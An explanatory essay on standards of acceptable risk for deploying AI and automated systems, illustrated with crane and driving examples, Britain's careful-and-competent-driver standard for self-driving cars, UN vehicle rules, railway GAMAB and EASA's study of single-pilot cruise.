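# How Safe an AI System Must Be Before Deployment: Baselines, Benefits and Acceptable Risk

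## What it means to ask whether an AI system is safe enough

When an organisation wants an AI system to take over work that people or older machines now do, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Almost no technology is free of danger, so they must decide how much danger to accept and in exchange for which benefits. Transport regulators make this decision about driverless cars, hospitals about software that reads scans, and AI developers about general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

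Suppose a port employs people to drive the cranes that unload container ships, which is dangerous for both the drivers and the dockworkers below. A supplier offers an AI system that would drive the cranes for far less money, but one more person would be seriously injured for every million lifts. The port's safety officer might refuse any machine that hurts more people than are hurt now. The finance director might answer that the port already accepts some danger and that the saving is large. A union representative might doubt the accident figures. They could argue for a long time without noticing that they disagree about different things.

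### Safety and risk

In engineering, a system can be safe and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Residual risk* is what remains after designers and operators have taken protective measures, such as adding a guard rail or an emergency stop. Some risk always remains, and the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context, based on its values at the time. ISO/IEC list cost effectiveness among the factors that help determine that level, and they say it should be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. A crane that was safe enough in 1990 may therefore not be safe enough today, even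 if the crane hasn't changed.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the definition to AI as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and adds that acceptability depends on whom the risk is acceptable to and what else is taken into account. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings similarly argued that people define and measure risk, whereas safety is a level of risk on which a society agrees. Better measurement alone therefore cannot settle whether a system is safe. Two people can agree that the new cranes will cause 11 injuries per million lifts and still disagree about whether that is safe.

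*Absolute risk* is the total harm to expect from a system, without comparison to anything else. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with the new system and the risk at a chosen *baseline*, the level of safety that serves as the point of comparison. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from Australia's national science agency for judging AI systems that replace existing processes, write it as a subtraction:

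*marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk at the baseline*

A positive result means added risk, and a negative one means reduced risk. If the old cranes cause 10 injuries per million lifts and the new ones cause 11, the marginal risk is +1. The new cranes have a marginal risk of −4 when compared with a rival port's cranes, which cause 15.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally the easier of the two to measure. This holds especially for AI models, whose worst possible outcomes are rare and leave little data. But marginal figures mislead when given as percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

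A rate per use also hides the volume of use. Suppose the port makes five million lifts a year with the old cranes, at 10 injuries per million, and so has 50 injuries. A safer and cheaper system causes 8 per million, but it attracts so much traffic that the port now makes seven million lifts. The yearly count is 56. Each lift has become safer and more people at the port are getting hurt. (Whether that is a loss overall depends on where the extra lifts took place before. If the traffic came from a port with worse cranes, total injuries may have fallen.)

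### Four rules for deployment

Suppose the port can choose from three AI systems. The old process causes 10 serious injuries per million lifts. System A causes 8, B causes 10 and C causes 11. Compared with the old process, A saves $0.50 per lift, B saves $1 and C saves $3. For now, we assume that everyone knows these figures exactly.

Under the *improvement rule*, the port may deploy a system only if someone has shown that it is safer than the baseline. A passes, but B and C do not. The *parity rule* requires only that someone has shown the system to be at least as safe as the baseline, so B passes as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a working example from European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, roughly "at least as good overall"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than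 the existing state of the art.

The *trade-off rule* allows a system that is less safe than the baseline if its other benefits are large enough. Over a million lifts, C saves 3 million dollars and causes one additional serious injury, so the port may deploy it if whoever decides values preventing that injury at less than 3 million dollars. Engineers use a related but stricter rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) explains that some risks are worth taking in exchange for a benefit, but whoever takes them must reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. If a sensor costing 100,000 dollars would prevent C's extra injury, ALARP would probably require the port to buy it, whereas C meets the trade-off rule without it.

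A *fixed limit* drops the comparison and sets a level of absolute risk that no system may exceed, whatever it replaces. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At the port, everything depends on where the limit lies:

| Rule | A (8 injuries) | B (10 injuries) | C (11 injuries, largest saving) |
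|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement rule | Yes | No | No |
| Parity rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade-off rule | Yes | Yes | If the saving outweighs one more injury |
| Fixed limit of 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed limit of 9 | Yes | No | No |

A limit of 9 also rules out the old process, whereas the improvement, parity and trade-off rules do not test whether that process is acceptable. This is a weakness of any purely comparative rule. If the old cranes had caused 200 injuries per million lifts, the parity rule would allow a machine that also caused 200. Fixed limits have a different weakness. With the limit at 12, the port could replace the old cranes with C and accept an extra injury even if C saved nothing.

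Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) raised an older and more basic objection to fixed limits in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US nuclear regulator. They argued that no single number can express acceptable risk for a society, because accepting a risk means choosing between alternatives, and the choice depends on which alternatives are available. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, used driving to illustrate that one person's acceptable level of risk can also differ between decisions. A driver may take on more risk to pass a slow car, but reduce risk by putting off the trip home until well after the bars close, if waiting is little trouble.

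Regulators can combine the rules, as Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three bands. The unacceptable band begins at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for the sake of wider society. No benefit can justify an activity in this band, except in exceptional cases. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these bands, people may accept risk in return for benefits, which HSE says include lower production costs, provided that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better, so most other cases are decided by weighing risks against benefits.

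### Baseline, compensation and burden of proof

Someone who insists that an AI system "must be safer than people" is taking a position on three questions, usually without separating them: what baseline to compare the system with, what may make up for falling short of it, and who has to prove what.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a system passes. Suppose the port's regulator values preventing a serious injury at 1 million dollars. Compared with the old process, C saves 3 million dollars and causes one more injury, so it comfortably passes the trade-off rule. Compared with A, which is also on the market, C saves 2.5 million dollars and causes three more injuries, so it fails. General-purpose AI models have more possible baselines. Williams and colleagues list human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model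 and a competitor's model. Even "human performance" is imprecise, since average driving performance includes that of drunk drivers.

Once the baseline is settled, evaluators must still decide what may count in favour of a system that falls short of it. Under the strict improvement and parity rules, nothing does. A looser version of parity allows a safety gain in one area to make up for a safety loss in another. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as "globally at least equivalent", meaning that an added risk may be acceptable if risks elsewhere fall by as much or more. For example, a crane that crushes more hands but drops fewer containers might pass. The trade-off rule also counts money, time and convenience.

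Chen and colleagues list cost as a risk alongside safety, privacy and fairness, but their method of comparison keeps savings separate from safety gains. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any of the selected dimensions and better on at least one. Where the results conflict, the evaluator marks the two systems as incomparable. C and the old process are incomparable because one is cheaper and the other is safer. To rank them, someone has to decide how much money preventing an injury is worth, and further measurement of either option cannot settle that.

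When the figures are doubtful, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof, whether the port must show that a crane is no more dangerous or the union must show that it is. The improvement and parity rules both put the burden on whoever wants to deploy. If the burden were reversed, the parity rule would permit any system that nobody had yet proved to be worse, which in the early days is nearly every system. Fischhoff would have divided the burden according to an analysis of how each technology's benefits and risks balance for the people it affects. If a technology failed the analysis, its backers would have to improve that balance or argue for special treatment. If it passed, its opponents would have to argue why it should meet a stricter test.

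### Being safer and showing it

The word "shown" in these rules, or "demonstrably" in many policies, adds a separate requirement, because a system can be safer than what it replaces without anyone being able to show it. Crane A's true rate is 8 injuries per million lifts, compared with 10 for the old process. Suppose the port tests A for a million lifts and counts 8 injuries. If injuries occur independently and by chance, a crane no better than the old process would produce 8 or fewer in about a third of such trials. Crane C, the most dangerous of the three, would do so in nearly a quarter of them. Ten million lifts would give much better evidence, because a crane with the old injury rate would produce 80 or fewer injuries only about 2% of the time. Before that much testing, a regulator who insists on strong proof will turn away A along with C, and one who does not may let in both, so how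 strong the proof should be is a further choice.

That calculation assumed that the port knows the old injury rate, but often nobody does. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations tend to accept an existing process because it has not caused a major failure or because nothing better is available, and rarely measure its risk. In their example, two people score each application on a scale of 1 to 5, and a third steps in when the weighted scores differ too much. The organisation would like to replace one of the scorers with a language model. It cannot check whether the new arrangement would be riskier than the old one, because no record exists of which past scores were right.

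Chen and colleagues trace such gaps to several causes. Sometimes the truth is unknowable, as when a court keeps a defendant in jail and so never learns what that person would have done on bail. Sometimes it emerges late, as when fraud by a supplier surfaces years after the contract, or takes too much work to establish, as it would if three experts had to spend five hours each on every paper that a conference receives. And sometimes an organisation could easily collect the information but prefers not to. They propose comparing systems on things that an evaluator can observe without knowing the right answer, such as whether the output stays the same when someone rewords the input. This helps only to a limited extent, because a model can be consistent by making the same mistake every time.

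For similar reasons, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims that a developer might make in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer can claim that the system is acceptably safe, or only that it is at least as safe as a named comparator. The paper reserves the comparative claim for cases where nobody can quantify absolute safety. The comparative claim is easier to support, but it doesn't show that the system is safe if the comparator is unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a new language model does as well as widely used ones on safety benchmarks, and the developer concludes that it is safe. The conclusion follows only if the widely used models are safe and the benchmarks measure the harms that matter.

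### Efficiency benefits and later safety benefits

Crane C has two possible defences, which are easy to confuse because both involve admitting the extra injury. The first is that C has an *efficiency benefit*, a gain other than safety, such as lower cost, saved time, less labour or wider access. C saves 3 dollars a lift. The second is that using C now could improve safety later. Engineers might learn enough from its accidents during a year of operation to reduce its rate from 11 injuries per million lifts to 6. At a million lifts a year, C would then cause 17 injuries over two years, compared with 20 under the old process.

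The appeal to efficiency requires an exchange rate between injuries and money, so anyone who thinks that no saving can justify an injury will reject it whatever the rate. The appeal to later safety compares only injuries, and even a supporter of the improvement rule could accept it by counting them over two years instead of one. But it depends on a forecast that C will improve enough. If C's rate falls only to 10, the port never makes up for the extra injury in the first year. And if the engineers could have learned as much from a simulator, or from running A, the later improvement did not require that injury.

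HSE gives electricity as a case where the safety gain is plain. Electricity kills a number of people in Britain every year, but it saves many more by lighting and heating homes and by running lifts and life-support machines. HSE also claims more broadly that many activities of similarly low risk add to the nation's wealth and so to health and longevity, which turns an efficiency benefit into a safety benefit. That may well hold for a whole economy over decades, but it is weak support for one crane at one port. If the port spends C's savings on barriers that keep dockworkers away from moving loads, it can count the injuries that the barriers prevent. If the money goes to shareholders or into lower prices, the case for C again depends on the exchange rate.

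## Which human performance should be the standard

"Safer than a human" may mean safer than the average person or safer than an alert person who has never had an accident. In Britain's long debate over self-driving cars, people have proposed quite different drivers as the standard.

The *average driver's* crash rate is all crashes divided by all miles driven, including those of people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The *careful and competent driver*, a benchmark from British law on careless and dangerous driving, excludes such drivers. The accident-prevention charity RoSPA, in *Automated vehicles* (2025), takes "careful" to mean attentive, unimpaired and law-abiding, and "competent" to mean skilled enough to anticipate other people, spot hazards early and adjust to conditions.

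The standard of a driver who *causes no accident by fault* sounds similar, but it may be easier or harder for a machine to meet. Suppose another car runs a red light. A careful driver sees it coming and brakes, while a machine that relies on its own green light gets hit. The law blames the other driver, so the machine still meets the standard despite a crash that a careful person would have avoided. But RoSPA points out that even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses. If some of those lapses cause crashes, a machine would have to drive better than careful people to meet the standard.

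An *ideal driver* has no lapses. According to the UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), one operator already compares its cars with a model of a driver who never gets tired or distracted.

Finally, the human may already have help from a machine. The law firm CMS notes that the European Union requires a range of advanced safety technologies in all new vehicles. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a careful driver's crashes from 1 per million miles to 0.7. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than that driver in an old car but more dangerous than the same driver in a new one. For somebody choosing between two new cars, the assisted driver is the relevant comparison.

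### What the average hides

Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of the distance on a country's roads and have 1 crash per million miles, while impaired drivers cover the other 20% and have 6. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 crashes per million miles, twice the careful drivers' rate, because impaired drivers have 60% of the crashes. A machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles has 25% fewer crashes per mile than the average, but a careful driver who switches to it has 50% more.

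Whether the machine reduces crashes overall depends on whose driving it replaces. Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year and have 200 crashes. The table shows the new yearly total if a machine takes over 20 million of those miles or, in the last row, adds 20 million miles of new journeys. It compares the machine at 1.5 with one that matches careful drivers at 1.0.

| Who would have driven the machine's 20 million miles | Total crashes, machine at 1.5 | Total crashes, machine at 1.0 |
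|---|---|---|
| Careful and impaired drivers, in proportion | 190 | 180 |
| Only careful drivers | 210 | 200 |
| Only impaired drivers | 110 | 100 |
| Nobody | 230 | 220 |

At 1.5, the machine adds half a crash for every million careful miles it replaces and prevents 4.5 for every million impaired ones. It therefore reduces crashes as long as more than a tenth of the miles it takes over would otherwise have had an impaired driver. A robotaxi outside a bar at closing time probably clears that threshold easily. A driverless lorry that replaces rested, sober professionals may not. (The two groups consist of miles rather than people. Somebody who drives carefully to work and drunk from parties would gain a lot by handing over only the trips home from parties.)

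If a machine drives as safely as careful drivers, who switches to it is much less of a worry, because replacing anyone's driving with it cannot increase crashes. But the total stays at 200 if only careful drivers switch, and it rises if people use the machine for extra journeys.

The average also depends on factors unrelated to the machine, so an average-driver standard is easiest to pass in the countries with the worst drivers. If the police halved impaired driving and careful drivers took over those miles, the average would fall to 1.5, and the same machine would no longer beat it.

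There is still a decent case for using the average driver as the standard. If the machine replaces all kinds of driving in proportion, the average correctly predicts total crashes. A regulator who insisted on the careful driver would reject the machine at 1.5, even though it would prevent 10 crashes a year, or 90 if it replaced only impaired trips. But the case depends on knowing who will switch, and a regulator deciding before launch can only guess.

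### How Britain chose the careful driver

The British debate grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. According to the Department for Transport, they put forward three possible standards for a self-driving car: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In their joint report of January 2022, the Commissions left the choice to politicians and recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the time proposed the competent and careful driver standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

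Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them.

A self-driving car can meet the careful-driver aim without making the roads safer. The machine at 1.0 in the table meets that aim in every row, but total crashes fall only where it replaces some impaired driving. Judging the road-safety aim also requires comparing a future with self-driving cars to one without them, in which human driving may have become safer. The government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035 than in 2022 to 2024. If better roads and driver-assistance technology would have achieved most of that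 anyway, self-driving cars have to improve on a much safer baseline than today's.

In the summer of 2025, the government called for evidence on how to set the standard. The Department for Transport summarised the 80 responses in a second paper under the same title, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They included 11 from safety and road-user groups, 9 from insurers and 7 from developers and manufacturers. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" too low. Some said it implied accepting the present number of deaths and serious injuries. That objection seems mistaken if the machines replace a fair share of bad driving. In the example above, replacing every driver with a machine at 1.0 would halve the crashes. Others argued that the standard was unambitious for machines that detect more than people do and never get distracted. RoSPA therefore wants the careful driver to be "a floor, not a ceiling".

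Other respondents found the standard too vague. They argued that "careful and competent" means different things to different people, and that case law on careless and dangerous driving gives no absolute standard either. One questioned whether anybody could identify careful and competent drivers to compare with a machine. RoSPA's figures suggest this would be hard. It reports that a typical British driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, and it cites estimates of one serious or fatal collision every one to two million miles. At those rates, most drivers, careful or not, would never have such a collision, so a clean record is weak evidence that somebody drives carefully.

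Some respondents also warned against a higher standard, which they expected to bring longer checks and higher costs. These could keep companies out of the market and slow deployment. One respondent feared that other road users would find the cars' driving excessively cautious.

The government's draft Statement, published on 17 June 2026, set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department argues that cars built to this standard should make the roads safer, because average driving includes impaired and distracted driving. It also cites the crash record of the American operator Waymo as evidence that current systems can do better than the average. It adds that no definition of a higher standard exists, and that a higher standard could burden developers with requirements beyond those in the new United Nations rules.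 The department expects that this would slow authorisation, delaying the cars and their expected safety benefits.

The point about definitions is weak because it also counts against the chosen standard. The department concedes that the responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. It also observes that many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard matched those suggested for "careful and competent". If people cannot tell the two standards apart, a regulator will struggle to enforce either.

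The argument that a higher standard would delay the cars is more serious. If they are safer than the driving they replace, each year of delay means more deaths. But the department does not estimate how long the delay would last or how many crashes would happen in the meantime. Without those figures, it's hard to say whether the careful driver is the right standard or merely a convenient one.

### Behaviours instead of crash rates

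The draft's ten principles mostly describe how a car should drive. For example, it should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond to the emergency services. None of the principles sets a permitted number of crashes.

This is mainly because the transport secretary must decide whether a car can travel safely before companies deploy it widely, and its crash rate only becomes clear afterwards. Early deployments will also be too small to show reliably whether a car has met a numerical target. Testers can observe behaviour in advance, in simulation, on a track or in a supervised trial. After deployment, if a car hits a cyclist, an investigator can also check whether it slowed down and left enough room, whereas the fleet's crash rate reveals little about a single collision.

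Countries license people in roughly this way, and regulators have borrowed from that process. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Probably few ordinary motorists would qualify, so "careful and competent" may mean a noticeably better driver in the Netherlands than in Britain.

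Britain's transport department believes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. Nobody has yet tested this inference at scale. A driving test is reasonable evidence about a person, because somebody who handles 40 minutes of traffic sensibly will probably also recognise a child in a Halloween costume. It is weaker evidence about software, which may fail in ways that no human would. Some respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated cars might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios, and in a fleet with shared software every car could make the same mistake. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the transport secretary to monitor the fleet and report on its performance every year, but this monitoring starts only once the cars are on the road.

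The government comes closest to defining its human standard in the tenth principle, which covers local conditions. Where a safety argument relies on comparisons with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. This would exclude a sober, attentive person who habitually drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone.

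The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS. ITS UK, a transport-technology industry body, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December 2026, so the standard remains a draft. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the final Statement would come before it for approval in 2027. The department expects the wider legal regime to be in place in the second half of 2027.

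### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations rules on automated driving use nearly the same human benchmark as the British draft. They require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026.

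The forum approved two instruments with different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template for a broader group, including the United States and China. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, a vote in the forum is enough to establish the template. Each country then decides how much of it to take into national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

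The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for the binding one takes longer. In a formal notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, which fits the British government's expectation of early 2027.

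Like Britain, the UN forum set no numerical limit. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case. Sidley notes that the draft template required them to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and set qualitative duties, such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance requirements.

The rules leave manufacturers considerable freedom to define the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises proposed guidance. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour, or combine the two, and the guidance would not favour any one approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed similar wording in May 2026, and a UN working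 party was still discussing the guidance in September.

One manufacturer could therefore compare its car with crash data from sober drivers while another tested for a list of good driving habits, and both could say they had met the same standard. This flexibility makes sense while nobody knows which method predicts crashes best. But countries under the binding regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a car that passed one authority's version of the careful driver could be sold in a country whose authority would have chosen a stricter one. The requirement to account for national differences helps only if the approving authority checks them properly.

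### When the alternative is no service

All of these standards assume that a person would otherwise do the work, but often nobody would. In a hypothetical village a day's travel from the nearest doctor, an AI system could advise people with a fever on whether to make the journey. Of every 100 villagers with a dangerous infection, 30 now recognise the danger and reach hospital in time. The system would send 80 of the 100, and a doctor in the village would send 95. The system would therefore miss 15 more people than a doctor would, but it would get 50 more to hospital in time than get there now.

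It would be odd to refuse the villagers the system because a doctor they cannot see would do better. But the comparison with no service, like the comparison with the average driver, hides the people the system makes worse off. If the system is right about 80% of patients in each group, it helps 56 of the 70 who would not have gone to hospital, but wrongly reassures 6 of the 30 who would have. A simple safeguard, such as telling people to go if they feel something is badly wrong, might save some of the 6. The village would also have to count false alarms, since each one makes a healthy person travel for two days.

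In transport, the same baseline can have the opposite effect. Some respondents to the British call for evidence argued that self-driving cars could give disabled and older people more mobility and independence, though none of the 80 respondents was a disability group. A blind man with no bus and nobody to drive him may stay at home. The trips he doesn't take cause no crashes, so even an excellent self-driving car adds some risk to the road. Against a baseline of no service, the car therefore fails even the parity rule and needs the trade-off rule, with the man's mobility as the benefit. The medical system can pass the improvement rule against that baseline because an untreated infection harms the patient.

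A pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car already shares the road with human drivers and has no reason to accept a worse driver because the passenger has no bus. For people outside the car, "better than nothing" is therefore too low a standard, and the careful human driver is still a sensible benchmark. The case for a lower standard is strongest when the person who lacks the service also bears the risk and understands how limited the system is.

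Anyone who uses no service as the baseline should have to show that there would otherwise be none, and for how long. If the health authority could send a nurse next year who would catch 90 of the 100 infections, the system should count as a stopgap. If the authority cancels the nurse because the system has arrived, the villagers end up worse off than they would have been without the system, even though it is better than what they had before. An authority could also make its system look better by closing a working clinic and then comparing the system with no service.

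In many cases, a human expert is available only part of the time. A hospital might have nobody to read a brain scan taken at 2 a.m. until a specialist arrives at 8. Software that is less accurate than the specialist could still prevent harm if a six-hour delay would endanger the patient and the specialist checks the software's answer in the morning. When the specialist is available, the same software must meet a much higher standard. Approval granted because no expert is available should therefore cover only the places and hours where that is true.

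## The requirement to be at least as safe as what is replaced

Regulators often require a new system only to match the baseline they have chosen. For example, under the U.S. Code's *Waivers, exemptions, and pilot programs*, the transportation secretary may waive a safety regulation for commercial lorries for up to three months if the waiver is in the public interest and is likely to leave safety at least as high as it would be without the waiver. "Likely" is a fairly low standard of proof. Other versions of this rule require stronger proof, and they also differ in whether a safety gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

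### What "globally" means in GAMAB

The railway principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good") allows that kind of compensation, because "globally" refers to the system's total risk. Under the European railway standard EN 50126, it covers new guided transport systems, such as metros and tramways, and the supplier may choose how to divide the total risk among hazards.

Suppose a metro with human drivers has 10 deaths per billion journeys, 4 from collisions and derailments and 6 from accidents at the platform edge. Driverless trains would cut the deaths from collisions and derailments to 1, but with no driver watching the doors, platform deaths would rise to 8. The total would fall from 10 to 9, so the new trains would meet the requirement if the regulator compared total deaths, but not if it compared each hazard separately.

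Comparing total risk makes sense because new technology rarely fails in the same ways as old technology. A train line without driving software has no deaths from software faults, so a rule that compared each hazard separately would require an automated line to have none either, a standard that hardly any automated system could meet.

Adding up different harms requires a common unit. If the driverless metro prevents one death but causes 30 more broken wrists, somebody must decide how many broken wrists are as bad as a death. GAMAB therefore needs an exchange rate between harms, even though the parity rule leaves money out. The evidence may also be stronger for some parts of the total than for others. If engineers know the collision figure from years of experience on other lines but are guessing at the platform figure, the decision to pass the trains depends on a guess.

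### Equivalent level of safety in aviation

Aviation has a similar rule, called *equivalent level of safety*. When an aircraft design does not meet a detailed requirement, authorities can still approve it if other features make it equally safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the same test to a proposal for flying with fewer pilots.

According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. If two pilots could take turns resting, airlines might not need the extra pilots they carry on long flights. The manufacturers would compensate for the absent pilot with measures such as help from the ground, a cockpit that reduces the pilot's workload, and equipment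 that detects when the pilot is no longer fit to fly.

EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought the results together. (The first abbreviation stands for "extended minimum-crew operations", the official name for single-pilot cruise. The second stands for "single-pilot operations", in which one pilot would fly the whole way.)

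Single-pilot cruise would begin only if the autopilot was on, there were no serious faults and no bad weather was expected. The pilots would brief each other, and one would leave to rest. In the experiments, this period lasted 150 minutes, including time to wake up, recover and hear a second briefing. If a situation was too much for one person, the pilot flying would end the period early and wake the other. The closest practice on today's two-pilot flights is "controlled rest", a nap of at most 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

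The researchers first described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from routine radio calls to a hijacking, and then examined how one pilot would manage each. They drew on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They studied fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and various failures in an A350 simulator. The survey had 6,300 respondents, according to the companion report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

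### What the researchers found

*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes, so Rutten and colleagues advise against letting a pilot take the controls or join in decisions immediately after waking. But pilots in the simulator found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery time. Several called the idea unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking up and something had gone wrong. Letting pilots judge their own readiness would not solve the problem, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

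In the simulator, crews whose rest was cut short handled an engine fire as well as crews whose rest was not interrupted, which is better than the literature would suggest. However, there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment is little evidence of how a pilot woken by the fire would perform. Crews also reported that they found it hard to work as a team again after an interruption.

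A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before becoming too confused to act. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time, and the researchers could not say whether this was feasible. A resting pilot on a long flight faces the same problem today, but those flights carry extra crew, so two other pilots are still at the controls.

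The lone pilot may also fall ill or fall asleep. In a simulator study from 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the standard for any replacement, and found no single instrument that could meet it for every kind of incapacitation. Cameras and heart monitors miss things a colleague would notice, such as odd remarks or a change in skin colour. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes but might discover the problem 14 minutes too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

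Such problems may be common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe fatigue. At that rate, subtle incapacitation would occur in about one in 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The estimate depends on pilots' own reports and leaves out cases that nobody noticed. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

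Rutten and colleagues report in the companion study that, in American accident records from the 1980s, pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 such events, with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The two groups of flights involved different aircraft and different kinds of trip, and single-pilot cruise would keep a second pilot on board, so the records do not measure the risk of the new concept. They do suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how quickly someone else can take over.

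Finally, two pilots check each other's work. In one experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. That is a single case, but almost all participants in the experiment raised concerns about the missing checks. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks but found nothing that could replace a colleague's judgement across the board. (They also point out that healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, while the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in.)

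### What it means that nobody could demonstrate equivalence

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not show that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The researchers expected some functions to get worse, since an incapacitated pilot would probably go unnoticed for longer. But the aviation test concerns overall safety, and the final report gives no accident rate for either way of flying.

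Part of the reason is that manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot. Rutten and colleagues write several times that they therefore could not estimate how well those systems would work. Under the parity rule, the missing information counts against the proposal. This seems right, because the manufacturers knew what they planned to build, and if missing information counted in their favour, they would benefit from withholding it. Still, opponents of single-pilot flying should be careful about citing the study as proof that it is unsafe, because the answer might change with a better cockpit and full disclosure.

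The study also found little financial benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, while most other costs would stay the same. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming that the limits on how long pilots may work would not change. Airlines might save money if regulators let two pilots work longer because each could sleep on board, but the researchers found no sign that such a change was planned. Without it, single-pilot cruise would also have difficulty meeting the trade-off rule, because it would offer little benefit to offset any loss of safety.

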